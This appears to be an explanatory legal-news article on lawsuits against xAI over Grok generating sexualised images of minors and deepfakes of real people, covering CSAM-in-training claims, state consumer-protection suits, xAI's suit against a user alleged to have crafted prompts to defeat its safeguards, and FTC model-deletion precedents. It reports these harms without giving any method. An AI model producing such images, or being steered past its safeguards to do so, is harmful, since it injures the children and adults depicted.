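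In January, Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, a denial that concerned Grok's output. He also implied that users were mainly responsible for the images and wrote that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal", CyberScoop reports. If Musk didn't know of such images, that would help xAI dispute that it knew of them before his post, but it would not help much with images Grok made after that month's reports.

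In July 2026, xAI also sued a user, a South Carolina man who had been arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. It alleges that he broke its terms of service by using Grok to generate CSAM and that he designed his prompts to defeat its safeguards. In *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible for what*, Stanciuc (2026) describes the suit as apparently the first time an AI developer has sued a customer over its own model's output.

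That argument doesn't rebut the training allegation, because xAI and its suppliers chose the training data. It might still persuade a jury that a user bears most of the blame for a generated picture.

Another of xAI's suits is about where people may sue it. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over Grok deepfakes of her. xAI sued her in Texas, alleging that she breached its terms by suing in New York, a tactic she called "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026).

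xAI's most recent statement answered lawsuits that Oregon and Virginia filed on 23 November 2026. The company, now called SpaceXSI, said that sexual content involving minors "whether real or AI-generated, is abhorrent" and has no place on X or in Grok. It blamed "bad actors" and said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections, as Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, reports.

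The states are suing under consumer protection law, arguing that the companies presented their products as safe while leaving out standard safeguards. Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. Duncan (2026), in *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok*, says Oregon's case is about a failure to prevent Grok from generating sexualised images. Neither account mentions an allegation that xAI trained Grok on CSAM. The states could still ask about training data in discovery, since filtering it is one of the safeguards other developers use.

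### Destroying the files, or the model

Doe wants the court to order xAI to destroy CSAM. The Daily Journal says the request covers material that xAI allegedly generated, while Gizmodo says it also covers pictures that xAI could use for training. Sections 2255 and 2252A(f) both allow a judge to issue such an order.

Destroying the files immediately would destroy evidence, so a judge could first order xAI to isolate the datasets and stop using them, and have an expert record the hashes, sources and dates.

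Deleting the files would leave any model trained on them unchanged. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has gone further in several settlements:

- Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed in 2021 to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures, as well as pictures from deactivated accounts.
- WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to delete data it had collected from children without their parents' consent and to destroy any algorithms derived from it.
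- Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, agreed in 2023 to delete photographs it had collected for face recognition, along with models built from them.

These settlements show that an American order can require a company to destroy a model as well as its data. But the companies consented, their models had much narrower uses than Grok, and a federal agency negotiated the terms. Private plaintiffs have won less. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, it promised to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

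If Doe asked for Grok's image model to be deleted, xAI would argue that deletion was out of proportion to a few files among a billion. A judge might find retraining easier to justify if Grok could reproduce her likeness without an uploaded image and xAI had no reliable way to stop it. Her request would be weaker if xAI had already retired the model.

### The state of the case in December 2026

The court first assigned the suit to Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, who can decide it only if all parties consent. Otherwise the court would reassign it to a district judge. No report published by early December describes a reassignment, a motion to dismiss or an order combining the case with another. Nor does any confirm that the case-management conference scheduled for 25 November took place.

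A long quiet period would not be unusual. A defendant that agrees to accept a complaint without formal delivery has 60 days to respond. If xAI did so, its deadline would have been late October at the earliest, and parties often agree to more time.

The court may eventually coordinate Doe's case with the Tennessee one, since both accuse xAI of generating CSAM of real people. On the day Doe filed, *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that two law firms were asking to lead litigation on that subject in San Jose. Combining the cases would avoid duplicate work on how Grok generates images, but Doe would need separate evidence that her old images were in the training data.

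xAI may also try to move or pause Doe's case, as it tried to do in the separate deepfake case. It asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move that case to Texas, where X's terms require users to sue, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit Over Deepfake*. Pitts refused both requests on 28 September, Law360 reports. In August another California judge had rejected a similar transfer request because Grok's screens didn't make its terms conspicuous enough, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

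Doe may have an even better answer to a transfer request. Her claims concern images that other people circulated or generated, so xAI would have to explain why terms of service should bind her. She also has reason to expect to remain anonymous. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that the plaintiffs in the deepfake case may keep their pseudonyms because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable.
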